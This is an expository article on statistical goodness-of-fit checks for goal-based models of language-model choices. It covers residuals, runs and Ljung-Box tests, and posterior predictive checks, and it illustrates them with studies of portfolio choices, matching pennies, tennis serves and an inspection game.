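# Goodness-of-fit and posterior predictive checks on AI behavioral data

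## Goal-based models of choice and what their errors can show

A goal-based model predicts an agent's choices from the outcomes the agent seems to seek or avoid, using a rule that turns the values of those outcomes into choice probabilities. Economists and psychologists developed these models to describe people, and researchers now also fit them to language models, for example to estimate how much financial risk a system will accept or how it weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm. No goal-based model predicts every choice. Goodness-of-fit checks are statistical methods for studying its prediction errors, especially whether they are random or follow a pattern.

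### A choice between two portfolios

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses an investment question as its example. Option A is a portfolio with an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far returns stray from their average) of 10 percent. Option B has an expected return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent. The respondent must reply with one letter. The choice depends on how much risk the respondent will accept for a higher return, so neither answer is correct in itself.

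Suppose an analyst thinks that a certain language model weighs return against risk in such a way that A is worth 2 to it and B is worth 3 (both numbers are made up). The softmax choice rule turns these values into probabilities. An option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value times a number β, the inverse temperature:

P(B) = exp(3β) / (exp(2β) + exp(3β))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(3β) gives P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). The two values affect this probability only through their difference, which is 1 here. When β is 0, the values have no influence and each option has probability 0.5. At β = 0.85 the probability of B is 0.70, and at β = 5 it is 0.993. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses the same rule for people playing slot machines. Their choices are completely random when β is 0, and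 they always choose the better machine when β is infinite.

Choices alone cannot determine both β and the scale of the values, because doubling the values and halving β leaves every probability the same. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore fix the noise at 1 and interpret only ratios of costs when they infer the costs that language models attach to diagnostic mistakes in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, instead gives the worst consequence a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1.

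The inverse temperature, β, is easy to confuse with a language model's sampling temperature. A user or developer sets the sampling temperature to control how randomly the model picks its next word, whereas an analyst estimates β from the model's choices. Helzner estimated β at different sampling temperatures. When OpenAI's GPT-4o chose among gambles on urns, the estimate fell from about 110 to about 52 as the sampling temperature rose from 0 to 1.5. These estimates are so large because utilities run only from 0 to 1 and the gambles differed little. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimates rose and fell with no clear trend.

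### Residuals

The analyst asks the system the portfolio question 100 times and records y = 1 for each choice of B and y = 0 for each choice of A. The residual is y − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to B. With p = 0.70, the residual is 0.30 when the system chooses B and −0.70 when it chooses A. No single residual is zero, but if the model is right, the expected residual is zero, because on average 70 percent of the residuals are 0.30 and 30 percent are −0.70.

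A residual of a given size is more surprising at some probabilities than at others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing by the standard deviation of y, which gives the standardized residual:

(y − p) / sqrt(p(1 − p))

At p = 0.70 the divisor is 0.458, so the standardized residual is 0.65 for a choice of B and −1.53 for a choice of A. At p = 0.95 the residual for a choice of A is −4.4, because the model gave A a probability of only 0.05. When the model's probabilities are right, standardized residuals have mean 0 and variance 1 at every p, so the analyst can pool residuals from questions with very different probabilities.

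### Random error and patterned error

Some error is unavoidable because a language model's output is a random draw. The system scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax formula, and samples one token. Buchanan and Foster prove that this procedure is mathematically equivalent to a standard model in economics, in which the chooser adds an independent random shock to each option's value and picks the option with the highest total. Even an analyst who knew the true probabilities would therefore predict B and be wrong about 30 times in 100. Setting the sampling temperature to zero removes the random draw but not all the error, since real data sets contain many different questions and the analyst's values don't capture every difference between them. Yamin and colleagues combine both sources of error into a single unexplained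 term.

Say the system chose B exactly 70 times out of 100, as the model predicted. The analyst had listed B first in half of the questions and second in the other half, and sorts the answers accordingly:

| Position of B | Questions | B predicted | B chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 35 | 45 |
| Second | 50 | 35 | 25 |
| Both | 100 | 70 | 70 |

The perfect match in the bottom row is not evidence for the model, because an analyst who does not know β in advance estimates it from these same answers and gets 0.85, the value that makes the prediction 70. The upper rows are more informative. Their residuals average 0.20 when B comes first and −0.20 when it comes second, so anyone who knows the order of the options can predict better than the model does. Effects like this occur in real systems. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to another place in the menu could change the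 value a language model assigned to it, and that adding a third, clearly worse asset could change how strongly the model preferred one of the other two.

If a model's errors are random, a better model cannot reduce them. If they follow a pattern, the model is missing something that affects the choices, and the gap may be in the goal, the choice rule or the description of the situation. A mistake about the choice rule can badly distort the inferred goal. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a person in a grid world who looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond that horizon. An observer who assumes softmax choice over the whole grid must conclude that the two rewards are nearly equal. A mistake about the situation can be even worse. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies a robot that learns a person's goals from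 their choices but is wrong about which options were available. In the most extreme case, it infers the opposite of what the person wants.

A goal-based model can also fail because it leaves out habit. Wilson and Collins describe a "choice kernel", a running record of how often someone has recently picked each option, which makes repeating a choice more likely whatever the options are worth. If the fitted model includes only values, this habit produces streaks of residuals with the same sign. A language model could show the same pattern when its earlier answers remain in its input, but not when the analyst sends each question as a separate, identical request, because the answers are then independent draws.

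The pattern of errors alone does not show which of a model's assumptions is wrong. Helzner gives an example from research on human choice, the Allais paradox, in which people's preferences among gambles conflict with expected utility theory (the theory that people choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility). The usual explanation is that people violate the independence axiom, which says roughly that a component common to two options should not affect the preference between them. The philosopher Isaac Levi instead dropped the assumption that people can compare any two options, and on his account the same choices do not violate independence. To decide between such explanations, the analyst needs further data for which they predict different results.

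### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

Before trying to explain the pattern, the analyst should check whether chance alone could have produced it. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the model's probabilities are right and that each choice is an independent draw from them. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as far from the prediction as the observed data, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold.

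The simplest model gives both options the same value, so it predicts that choices behave like flips of a fair coin. Suppose the agent picks B in 15 of 20 choices. A fair coin lands heads 15 or more times in 2.07 percent of 20-flip sequences, and 5 or fewer times just as often, so the two-sided p-value is 0.041. Analysts commonly reject a model when the p-value is 0.05 or below. A count of 14 gives 0.115, so with 20 choices they reject at 15 or more, or at 5 or fewer. If the fair-coin model is correct, this rule still rejects it 4.1 percent of the time, which is the rule's false-alarm rate.

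Power is the probability that the test rejects the model when the model is wrong in some specified way. An agent that picks B 70 percent of the time will average 14 B choices out of 20, which is too few to reject. It reaches the required minimum of 15 in only 42 percent of experiments, so the test misses this large bias more than half the time. With 100 choices, the power rises to about 98 percent.

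Low power is a practical problem in studies of language models. In one of Helzner's experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose among insurance claims. Its estimated β fell by only 2.9 per unit of sampling temperature, which is indistinguishable from no change. Helzner calculated that the experiment, with 300 choices at each of five settings, could reliably detect only slopes of at least about 36, roughly half the average β. GPT-4o's slope on the same task was about 25, so an effect of that size in Claude would probably have gone unnoticed.

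*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that a p-value measures how well the data agree with the tested hypothesis and every other assumption behind the test, including how researchers gathered the data and chose which results to publish, so a small p-value does not show which assumption failed.

### Global and local tests

A global test checks whether the model fits the whole data set, while a local test checks one named implication of the model, or its fit in one named part of the data. The two can give very different results, as the portfolio example shows. A natural global measure is the sum of the squared standardized residuals. The 70 choices of B contribute 30 and the 30 choices of A contribute 70, for a total of 100, which is exactly what we would expect from 100 choices if the model were correct. This total does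 not depend on where B was listed in the menu. A local test that compares how often B was chosen in each menu position, 45 out of 50 times in one and 25 out of 50 in the other, decisively rejects the model, because chance would produce so wide a gap in fewer than one data set in ten thousand.

Local tests require the analyst to know where to look. Someone who runs 20 independent local tests on a correct model, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. To guard against this, the analyst can name the tests before seeing the data or require smaller p-values when there are many tests. Global tests avoid this problem but have little power to detect misfit confined to a small or special part of the situations.

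Checks on choice models differ mainly in which feature of the errors they examine. Runs and autocorrelation tests detect choices that repeat or alternate more than independent draws would. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst simulates new data from the fitted model and sees whether the simulations reproduce chosen features of the real data. Calibration checks compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. For example, about 70 percent of the choices that the model gave a 70 percent chance should occur. Lack-of-fit tests compare the error that remains after the model is fitted with the error expected from chance.

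### Goals as whatever predicts well enough

For some philosophers, these checks bear on whether a system has goals at all. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a definition of interpretationism from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". *AI Wellbeing* (2025) associates this view with the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies it to language models' ability to refer to new things, arguing that this ability is easier to explain by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the models than by describing their internal workings.

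The hard part of applying the definition is deciding what counts as "sufficiently well". Random error should weigh little against an attributed goal, since no other attribution could predict the random variation any better. Patterned error is more serious, because some other description, perhaps with different goals or none, would predict better. But requiring errors to have no pattern at all would be too strict. Smolin and Wilder point out that people's choices also change with the wording of a question, and few would conclude that people have no beliefs. They leave open whether interpretationism is true, and allow that a skeptic could accept all their predictive results and still deny that language models believe anything. The checks are useful even to a skeptic, because they can show where an attributed goal predicts a system's behavior poorly.

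Passing a check shows only that this check found no misfit. Greenland and colleagues explain that a large p-value means the data are not unusual under the model, and that the same data may be just as ordinary under many other models. For example, Helzner ran 60 posterior predictive checks, using three summary measures on each of 20 fitted data sets, and none showed a sign of misfit. Yet Helzner's model cannot distinguish a system that dislikes gambles with unknown odds from one that is merely pessimistic about those odds, because the model's belief parameters can shift to account for the dislike. Any part of the dislike that these parameters cannot account for lowers the estimated β, and so looks like extra noise.

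## Mixed strategies in matching pennies: runs and autocorrelation tests

In the portfolio example, the analyst estimated the inverse temperature from the same answers used to test the model. In some games, there is nothing to estimate because theory fixes the choice probabilities in advance. In matching pennies, for example, two players each pick one of two actions simultaneously. One player wins if the actions match, and the other wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit a predictable player, so in theory both players choose at random, with specific probabilities. Such a plan is called a mixed strategy. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

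A player who follows the equilibrium makes independent random draws, so the residuals should be unrelated to anything else the analyst records, such as the previous choice or the order in which the prompt lists the actions.

### The game and the six models

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested this prediction on language models with a lopsided version of the game that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had earlier given to people. Each cell below shows Row's prize, then Column's, where u is a base prize in dollars and k is a multiplier.

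| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

If Row plays Top with probability p, Column's expected payoff is pu + 2(1 − p)u from Left and 2pu + (1 − p)u from Right. These are equal only when p is 1/2, and at any other p Column can exploit Row. The same calculation with Row's payoffs shows that Column plays Left with probability 1/k in equilibrium. Raising k therefore makes Top more rewarding for Row, but in equilibrium it changes only Column's behavior.

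Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8 and u to $10, $100 or $1,000, and had every model play both roles. The prompt listed the prizes but gave no probabilities and no instruction to randomize. Foster labeled the actions with neutral letters and wrote 12 versions of each prompt, one for each combination of three letter pairs, two ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and two listing orders.

Three of the models, Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, have public weights. Foster ran these on local hardware, sometimes asking for an immediate one-letter answer and sometimes for reasoning first. The other three, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, always reasoned before answering. Each open-weight model answered each version 40 times and each commercial model 10 times, always in a fresh conversation. Pooling the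 three base prizes gives 1,440 replies for each role and value of k for an open-weight model, and 360 for a commercial one. With 1,440 replies, a test has about 88 percent power to detect a share five percentage points from one half.

A separate task removed the opponent and the prizes. The model was instructed to choose one letter with a stated probability π and the other letter otherwise, for nine values of π from 1/100 to 99/100. In one arm, the model made ten choices in a row and saw a record of its earlier ones.

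### Even totals from one-sided answers

When Gemma 4 answered immediately as Row at k = 2 with a base prize of $100, it chose Top in 240 of 480 replies, exactly the 50 percent that equilibrium requires. But it chose Top every time in the six prompt versions that listed Top first and never in the six that listed it second. A global test of the overall share therefore finds a perfect fit, even though the predicted probability of 0.5 is wrong for every prompt.

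The even total at k = 2 follows from the design, so it carries no information about the model. With these prizes the game stays the same when both players swap their two actions, so each prompt text occurs twice among the 12 versions, with its first letter standing for Top in one and Bottom in the other. Any habit, however extreme, therefore averages out to one half. At k = 4 the symmetry is gone, but at the $100 prize Gemma 4 still chose the first-listed action every time, so its total was still 50.0 percent. Pooling all three prizes gives 55.8 percent, which Foster's test rejects. But the 5.8-point deviation poorly describes a model that gave the same answer to the same prompt about 97 percent of the time.

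The local test is a chi-square test of whether the 12 versions share one choice probability. For each version, it squares the gap between the observed count and the count implied by the pooled share, divides by the variance expected from chance, and sums the results across versions. At k = 2, a shared probability implies about 20 choices of Top out of 40 for each of Gemma 4's versions, with a variance of 10, but the actual counts are 40 or 0. Each version therefore contributes 400/10 = 40, for a total of 480. If the versions did share one probability, the total would average 11 and exceed 19.7 only 5 percent of the time. Foster ran this test on the immediate answers at k = 4 and k = 8, where the design does not force an even split, and rejected a common probability in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, base prize, role and k. Gemma 4 leaned toward the first-listed action, while Nemotron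 chose an action 48 percentage points more often when its letter was Z than when it was W.

When the models reasoned before answering, the misfit became visible in the pooled shares. At k = 8, each of the six chose Top as Row in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, close to the 96 percent that Goeree and Holt found among people. Where the payoffs favored one action, the prompt versions mostly agreed, so a test of the pooled share was enough to reject the equilibrium.

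A different goal-based model explains much of this. Suppose Row wants the largest expected prize and thinks Column is equally likely to play Left or Right. Top is then worth (k + 1)u/2 and Bottom 1.5u, so Row should play Top whenever k exceeds 2. In a sample of the models' reasoning that Foster read, five of the six Qwen3.8 replies as Row used this assumption. At k = 2 the two actions are worth the same, so a softmax choice rule gives each a probability of 0.5 at any inverse temperature. But with reasoning, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as Row at k = 2, and Qwen3.8 did so in 1,432. The softmax model predicts the total correctly but nearly every individual choice badly, because it gives tied actions equal probability, while these systems break ties by position.

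To an opponent who knows the prizes but not the layout of the prompt, Gemma 4's choices at k = 2 would look like coin flips. Foster measured what a better-informed opponent could earn. An imaginary opponent picked its action for each prompt using half of the replies and then played against the other half. When the models reasoned but had no source of random numbers, this opponent earned between 16 and 56 percent more than its equilibrium payoff, depending on the model. An opponent who has seen the same prompt before can therefore exploit this hidden regularity. The regularity also matters to anyone who uses the fitted probabilities to predict answers to particular prompts.

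### Wrong strategy or poor execution

A model that departs from equilibrium may have the wrong probabilities, or it may have the right ones but fail to sample from them. The task with stated probabilities tests only the sampling. At π = 1/2, Qwen3.8 chose the named letter in 66.5 percent of its immediate answers, Gemma 4 in 75.2 percent and Nemotron in 81.0 percent. When the stated probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 of its immediate answers, and reasoning made the other two models more deterministic as well.

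Gemini's average at π = 1/2 was much better, with the named letter chosen in 51 percent of replies. But the rate differed by position, at 35 percent when the named letter came first and 67 percent when it came second. With 60 replies in each position, a gap this wide would occur by chance in about one in 2,000 data sets.

Foster then gave the models a function that returns a random number between 0 and 1. In the stated-probability task, every model used it almost every time, and the average error fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 1 and 3, about what sampling noise alone would produce. In the game, Haiku called the function in nearly every decision and came close to equilibrium. Gemma 4 called it in only 7 percent of its decisions at k = 4 and k = 8, and kept choosing Top. This suggests that Haiku mainly lacked a way to randomize, while Gemma 4 had chosen a strategy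 that didn't require randomizing. Before they had the function, both models chose Top almost every time, so their game choices alone could not have revealed this difference.

### Choices that depend on earlier choices

These tests don't use the order of the replies, which is appropriate when the replies come from separate conversations. But in the arm with a record of past choices, each choice can depend on the ones before it.

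With the record, five of the six models chose the named letter in 49 to 55 percent of decisions at π = 1/2. Gemma 4's share moved from 74 to 50 percent, Luna's from 94 to 55, and Gemini's from 37 to 49. The five models reached these shares by alternating, switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, whereas independent draws would switch about half the time. The sixth, Nemotron, switched in 41 percent of decisions, and its share fell only from 88 to 65 percent.

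The sequences were also too evenly split. Ten fair draws split five and five with probability 252/1024, or about 25 percent, so about 12 of Gemma 4's 48 sequences should have done so, but all 48 did. A test of the overall share cannot detect this, because 240 choices out of 480 is exactly the expected count under fair play.

At π = 1/3, where simple alternation would give the wrong share, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 instead chose the named letter a nearly constant number of times per sequence. Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of its 48 ten-decision sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41, whereas independent draws would give exactly three in only about 12. A test of the overall share would not detect this pattern. A system that chose the letter three times in every sequence would choose it 144 times in 480 decisions, which is 16 below the expected 160, and the standard deviation of that count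 is 10.3. Across all the unequal probabilities, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 also almost never chose the less likely letter on the first decision of a sequence.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found a similar combination in older systems. West and Potts asked versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 for ten random integers from 0 to 10. In truly random lists, the most common number of repeats is three. The versions trained to follow instructions most often produced no repeats, which spread their totals more evenly over the numbers and made the order less random.

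### The runs test

A run is an unbroken stretch of the same choice, so the sequence ABBA has three. Given the number of each choice, the runs test checks whether the order contains too many or too few runs.

Ten choices with five A's and five B's can occur in 252 possible orders. If the draws are independent with a constant probability of A, each order is equally likely. A new run starts wherever two neighbors differ. The chance that a given pair of neighbors differs is 2 × (5/10) × (5/9) = 5/9, and there are nine pairs, so the expected number of runs is 1 + 9 × 5/9 = 6.

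The full distribution takes only counting. With six runs, each letter forms three. Five A's can divide into three runs in six ways, the B's can do the same, and either letter can come first, which gives 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 orders. The other counts follow in the same way:

| Runs | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 2 | 8 | 32 | 48 | 72 | 48 | 32 | 8 | 2 |

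For a randomly ordered sequence of n choices, with a of one kind and b of the other, the expected number of runs is 1 + 2ab/n and the variance is 2ab(2ab − n) / (n²(n − 1)). For five heads and five tails, the standard deviation is 1.49. Only two of the 252 possible orders alternate perfectly and so have ten runs, a chance of 0.8 percent.

The expected number of runs in ten plays split evenly between A and B is 6, slightly more than the 5.5 expected from ten fair coin flips, which switch half the time. When the split is known to be even, an A leaves four A's and five B's for the other nine places, so its neighbor is slightly more likely to be a B. An analyst who used 5.5 would find a little too much alternation in random sequences with an even split.

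### Lag-1 and Ljung-Box tests

The second common test measures whether neighboring residuals tend to have the same sign. Write z₁, z₂, … zₙ for the standardized residuals in order. The lag-1 statistic is

S = (z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + … + zₙ₋₁zₙ) / sqrt(n − 1)

If the model's probabilities are right and the choices are independent, each product has mean 0 and variance 1, and the products are uncorrelated. Their sum has variance n − 1, so S has mean 0 and variance 1. In long sequences S is roughly normal, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5 percent level. With a predicted probability of 1/2, every standardized residual is 1 or −1. Ten perfectly alternating choices give nine products of −1, so S = −9/3 = −3. A positive S means choices tend to repeat.

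Neighbors are not the only choices that can depend on each other. The sequence AABBAABBAA has lag-1 products that nearly cancel, with five of +1 and four of −1, and its five runs are not unusual either. But each choice is the opposite of the one two places earlier, so all eight products at lag 2 are −1. The Ljung-Box test covers several lags at once:

Q = n(n + 2) × [r₁²/(n − 1) + r₂²/(n − 2) + … + r_h²/(n − h)]

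Here r₁ is the autocorrelation at lag 1, r₂ the one at lag 2, and so on up to a lag h that the analyst chooses. For independent choices, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with h degrees of freedom. Squaring the autocorrelations prevents a positive one at one lag from canceling a negative one at another. The approximation needs long series, such as the blocks of 10,000 letters from *Eugene Onegin* in *Markov reads Pushkin, again* (2026). The paper marks each letter as a vowel or a consonant, tests up to lag 10, and finds p-values below 0.0001. For a series of ten choices, the analyst should get the p-value by simulation.

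### One sequence and forty-eight

One short sequence is weak evidence in either direction. If the analyst allows a 2.5 percent false alarm rate at each end, the runs test on a sequence of five heads and five tails can reject only at 2 or 10 runs, since 9 or more runs turn up by chance 4 percent of the time. An agent that switches with probability 0.8 has a strong habit, but a single test misses it nearly three times in four because only about 28 percent of the agent's evenly split sequences alternate perfectly.

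Summing over sequences gives a more powerful test. For 48 evenly split sequences, the expected total is 288 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.49 × sqrt(48), or 10.3. Foster reports switch rates rather than runs tests, but Gemma 4's switch rate of at least 80 percent implies at least 393 runs, about ten standard deviations above the expected total. The commercial models have only 12 sequences at each probability, but the evidence is still strong. Under fair, independent draws, each of their 108 neighboring pairs switches with probability 1/2, so 54 switches are expected. A rate of 80 percent gives 86, about six standard deviations more. These sums should exclude pairs made of the last choice in one sequence and the first choice in the next, because the two come from different conversations.

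Pooling sequences works when they deviate from independence in the same direction, but opposite deviations can cancel out. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write lists of 20 draws from five different distributions. For a fair coin, the lag-1 autocorrelation was −0.49 because the model alternated heads and tails. For a skewed choice among five options, it was +0.55 because the model wrote repeated values in blocks. The average over all five distributions was about 0.02, which on its own would suggest independent draws. The order of each list was also nearly the same in all ten attempts, so the model was reproducing one arrangement rather than drawing afresh.

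Such habits also change with a system's settings. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) collected supposedly random two-symbol sequences from 25 language models in 237 configurations, which differed in settings such as sampling temperature and system prompt. They computed 57 statistics for each sequence, over half from a standard suite of randomness tests that includes a runs test. A classifier trained on these statistics identified the right configuration from 32 sequences 77 percent of the time, so an order pattern found at one setting is a poor guide to the same model's behavior at another.

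### Serves at Wimbledon

Economists met the same problems earlier, when they studied professional tennis players. Serves that always go to the same side are easy to return, so in equilibrium the server should again choose sides independently at random. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) analyzed 3,026 first serves from ten championship matches. It split each match into four "point games" according to who was serving and from which side of the court, since the equilibrium mix may differ between them. In one match, Ken Rosewall served left half the time from one side of the court and 93 percent of the time from the other. Because points alternate between the two sides, combining his serves into one sequence could show a pattern even if he chose each serve independently.

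In equilibrium, a server should win equally often with serves to either side, and Walker and Wooders found that win rates across the 40 point games fitted this prediction well. However, the runs test rejected independence in five of the 40 games, when two rejections would be expected by chance. To test all 40 together, they converted each run count into a number that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the serves are independent, then compared the 40 numbers with a uniform distribution. Too few runs in some games and too many in others do not cancel out in this test, because too few give numbers near 0, too many give numbers near 1, and an excess of either distorts the distribution. The joint p-value was 0.001, mainly because the players switched sides too often.

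*Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?* applied the same tests to matches by men, women and juniors, and the serves passed all of them, contrary to the earlier finding. It argued that serves might still depend on earlier serves or their outcomes. Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Randomization and serial dependence in professional tennis matches*, calculated that two studies of that size would reach opposite conclusions about half the time. With 143,743 serves, Spiliopoulos overwhelmingly rejected independence. The runs test rejected it in 12 percent of individual point games, 9.5 percent for switching too often and 2.5 percent for switching too rarely. Players ranked first or second in the world tended to switch too rarely, so an average over all players understates how far individual players are from random.

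Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, analyzed nearly 500,000 serves and again rejected independence. The mean correlation between successive first serves was −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women. Part of this comes from short sequences. With about 30 serves in a point game, even independent serves would have an average correlation of roughly −0.03, for the same reason that five A's and five B's have six expected runs. The remaining correlation is still large enough to help an opponent. By their estimate, a man who serves equally to both sides overall will follow a serve to the right with another one about 42 percent of the time, and a woman about 34 percent. Men's win rates still fitted the equilibrium closely in this much larger data set. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, used a new method and rejected equal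 winning chances, but their result concerns payoffs, not the order of serves.

### Varying predictions and choices without an order

The classic runs test assumes that every choice has the same probability. Most goal-based models predict probabilities that vary by question, so the test can reject a model that is exactly right. Suppose the better option alternates between A and B, and the model correctly gives B probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and so on. Independent draws from these probabilities switch 82 percent of the time, which gives about 82 runs in 100 choices. The expected number under the test's assumption is about 51.

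The lag-1 statistic avoids this error because standardizing the residuals already allows for the different probabilities. But its normal approximation is less accurate in this example, where 81 percent of the products are −0.11, 18 percent are +1 and 1 percent are −9, so a few rare products determine the value of S. Simulation solves this problem. The analyst draws every choice from its predicted probability, computes the statistic, repeats this several thousand times, and counts how often the simulated value is at least as extreme as the observed one.

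The lag-1 statistic can also be positive when successive choices are independent. If the predicted probability is wrong, most residuals have the same sign, which raises the statistic just as persistence would. Nemotron's sequences give S of about 3.7 against a prediction of 1/2, but Nemotron chose the named letter 65 percent of the time, and independent draws with that probability would give an average S of about 1.9. The runs test is less vulnerable to this problem because it conditions on the number of times each choice was made.

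Replies from separate conversations have no natural order, but an analyst can create a meaningful one by sorting them by some feature of the question. Gemma 4's 480 replies at k = 2 contain two runs when sorted by whether the prompt listed Top first, compared with about 241 expected if they were shuffled at random. *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (2020) describes a similar graphical method, which orders the outcomes by predicted probability and plots the running sum of the residuals. A steady slope marks a range where the predictions are too high or too low.

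Sorting works only if the analyst picks the right feature and the misfit covers enough neighboring choices, so an error confined to a few questions can easily go unnoticed. It is also less sensitive than a direct comparison. In the portfolio example, sorting the 100 answers by the position of B gives a lag-1 statistic of about 1.7 on average, which is not significant, but comparing the two positions directly rejects the model decisively.

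## An inspection game: posterior predictive checks and the dispute over them

Most goal-based models, unlike the equilibrium in matching pennies, have parameters that the analyst must estimate from the agent's choices, and in many, each choice depends on earlier ones. For such models there is seldom a formula for how much a statistic should vary by chance, so the analyst simulates the variation from the fitted model. The Bayesian version of this method is the posterior predictive check, which Helzner used on the gambles data.

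### Simulating data from a fitted model

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior distribution, which assigns a plausibility to each parameter value before the data come in. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior distribution, which does the same once the data are known. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, set out a check built on the posterior:

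1. Fit the model to the real data y to get the posterior distribution of its parameters θ.
2. Draw one value of θ from the posterior.
3. Using that value, simulate a complete data set, y_rep, with as many agents and trials as the real one.
4. Compute a chosen statistic T on the simulated data, such as the share of trials on which the agent picked A.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times and see where the real T(y) falls among the simulated values.

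The posterior predictive p-value summarizes the last step:

p = P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y) = ∫ P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

In practice, the posterior predictive p-value is the fraction of simulated data sets whose statistic is at least as large as the statistic for the real data. A value near 0 or 1 means the model rarely produces data like the real data in this respect. Gelman and colleagues also recommend plotting the simulated values, because a plot shows how large the discrepancy is.

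The answer depends heavily on T. Suppose an agent alternates between A and B for 20 trials, choosing A 10 times. The model has one parameter, a constant probability of choosing A, with a flat prior (all values equally plausible). The simulated counts of A average 10 with a standard deviation of about 3, and the p-value is 0.56, so the model fits the count well. But the agent switched at all 19 opportunities. Even if the probability of A is one half, only 2 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences alternate perfectly, so the p-value for the number of switches is at most about two in a million. *Assessing Model Quality*, a chapter from a course on modeling cognition, describes a similar problem. If a participant repeats choices that win, a constant-probability model may match the participant's total but fail badly on the longest run of identical choices.

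### The employee, the employer and four models

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used the check to study whether language models anticipate an opponent's thinking. In its inspection game, an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee gains from shirking only if the employer does not inspect. The participant always played the employee, for 150 trials, against a computer program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices affected the employee's expectations.

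The participants were 67 people and several hundred runs of four language models: DeepSeek's chat model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. GPT-5 played 100 games. The other three each played about 50, plus about 50 more in which they were prompted to predict the employer's choice before making their own. Every prompt included the results of the last ten trials. Sohail and colleagues collected these data in August and September 2025, and newer systems have since replaced all four models.

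They fitted four models of choice to each group. Two of them rest on a quantity q, the employee's estimate of the probability that the employer will not inspect. In fictitious play, the employee updates q after every trial:

new q = q + η(e − q)

Here e is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 if it did, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. A softmax choice rule turns q into a probability of working:

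P(work) = 1 / (1 + exp(−15β(2 − 4q)))

Say η is 0.3, β is 0.1, and q starts at 0.5, where the worker is equally likely to work or shirk. If the employer does not inspect, q rises to 0.65, and the probability of working falls to 29 percent.

The second model, influence play, adds a term κ(c − w) to the update, where c is 1 if the employee worked and 0 otherwise, and w is the employee's estimate of the probability the employer assigned to the employee working. An employee who works when the employer expected shirking will therefore raise q, reasoning that the employer will now be less likely to inspect. When κ is 0, the model reduces to fictitious play. In the third model, reinforcement learning, the employee ignores the employer and adjusts the value of each action according to the payoffs it has brought. The fourth, mixed equilibrium, is a baseline in which each participant works with a constant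 probability.

### Ranking the models by their next-choice predictions

Sohail and colleagues ranked the models by leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates the probability a model would assign to each choice after being fitted to all the others. Summing the logarithms of these probabilities and multiplying by −2 gives the leave-one-out information criterion (LOOIC), and lower scores are better.

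Influence play scored best for people and for GPT-5. Reinforcement learning scored best for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek under the ordinary prompt, at 2,557 and 708 respectively. Under the prediction prompt, influence play scored best for GPT-4.1 and fictitious play for DeepSeek. For Gemini, no learning model beat the constant-probability baseline under the ordinary prompt, but influence play scored best under the prediction prompt.

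DeepSeek's score of 708 is very good. Over 7,500 choices, it means that the fitted model gave the actual choices a geometric mean probability of about 95 percent. The figure is 84 percent for GPT-4.1, 57 percent for GPT-5 and 54 percent for people, where guessing would give 50. By this standard, DeepSeek is the best understood of the four.

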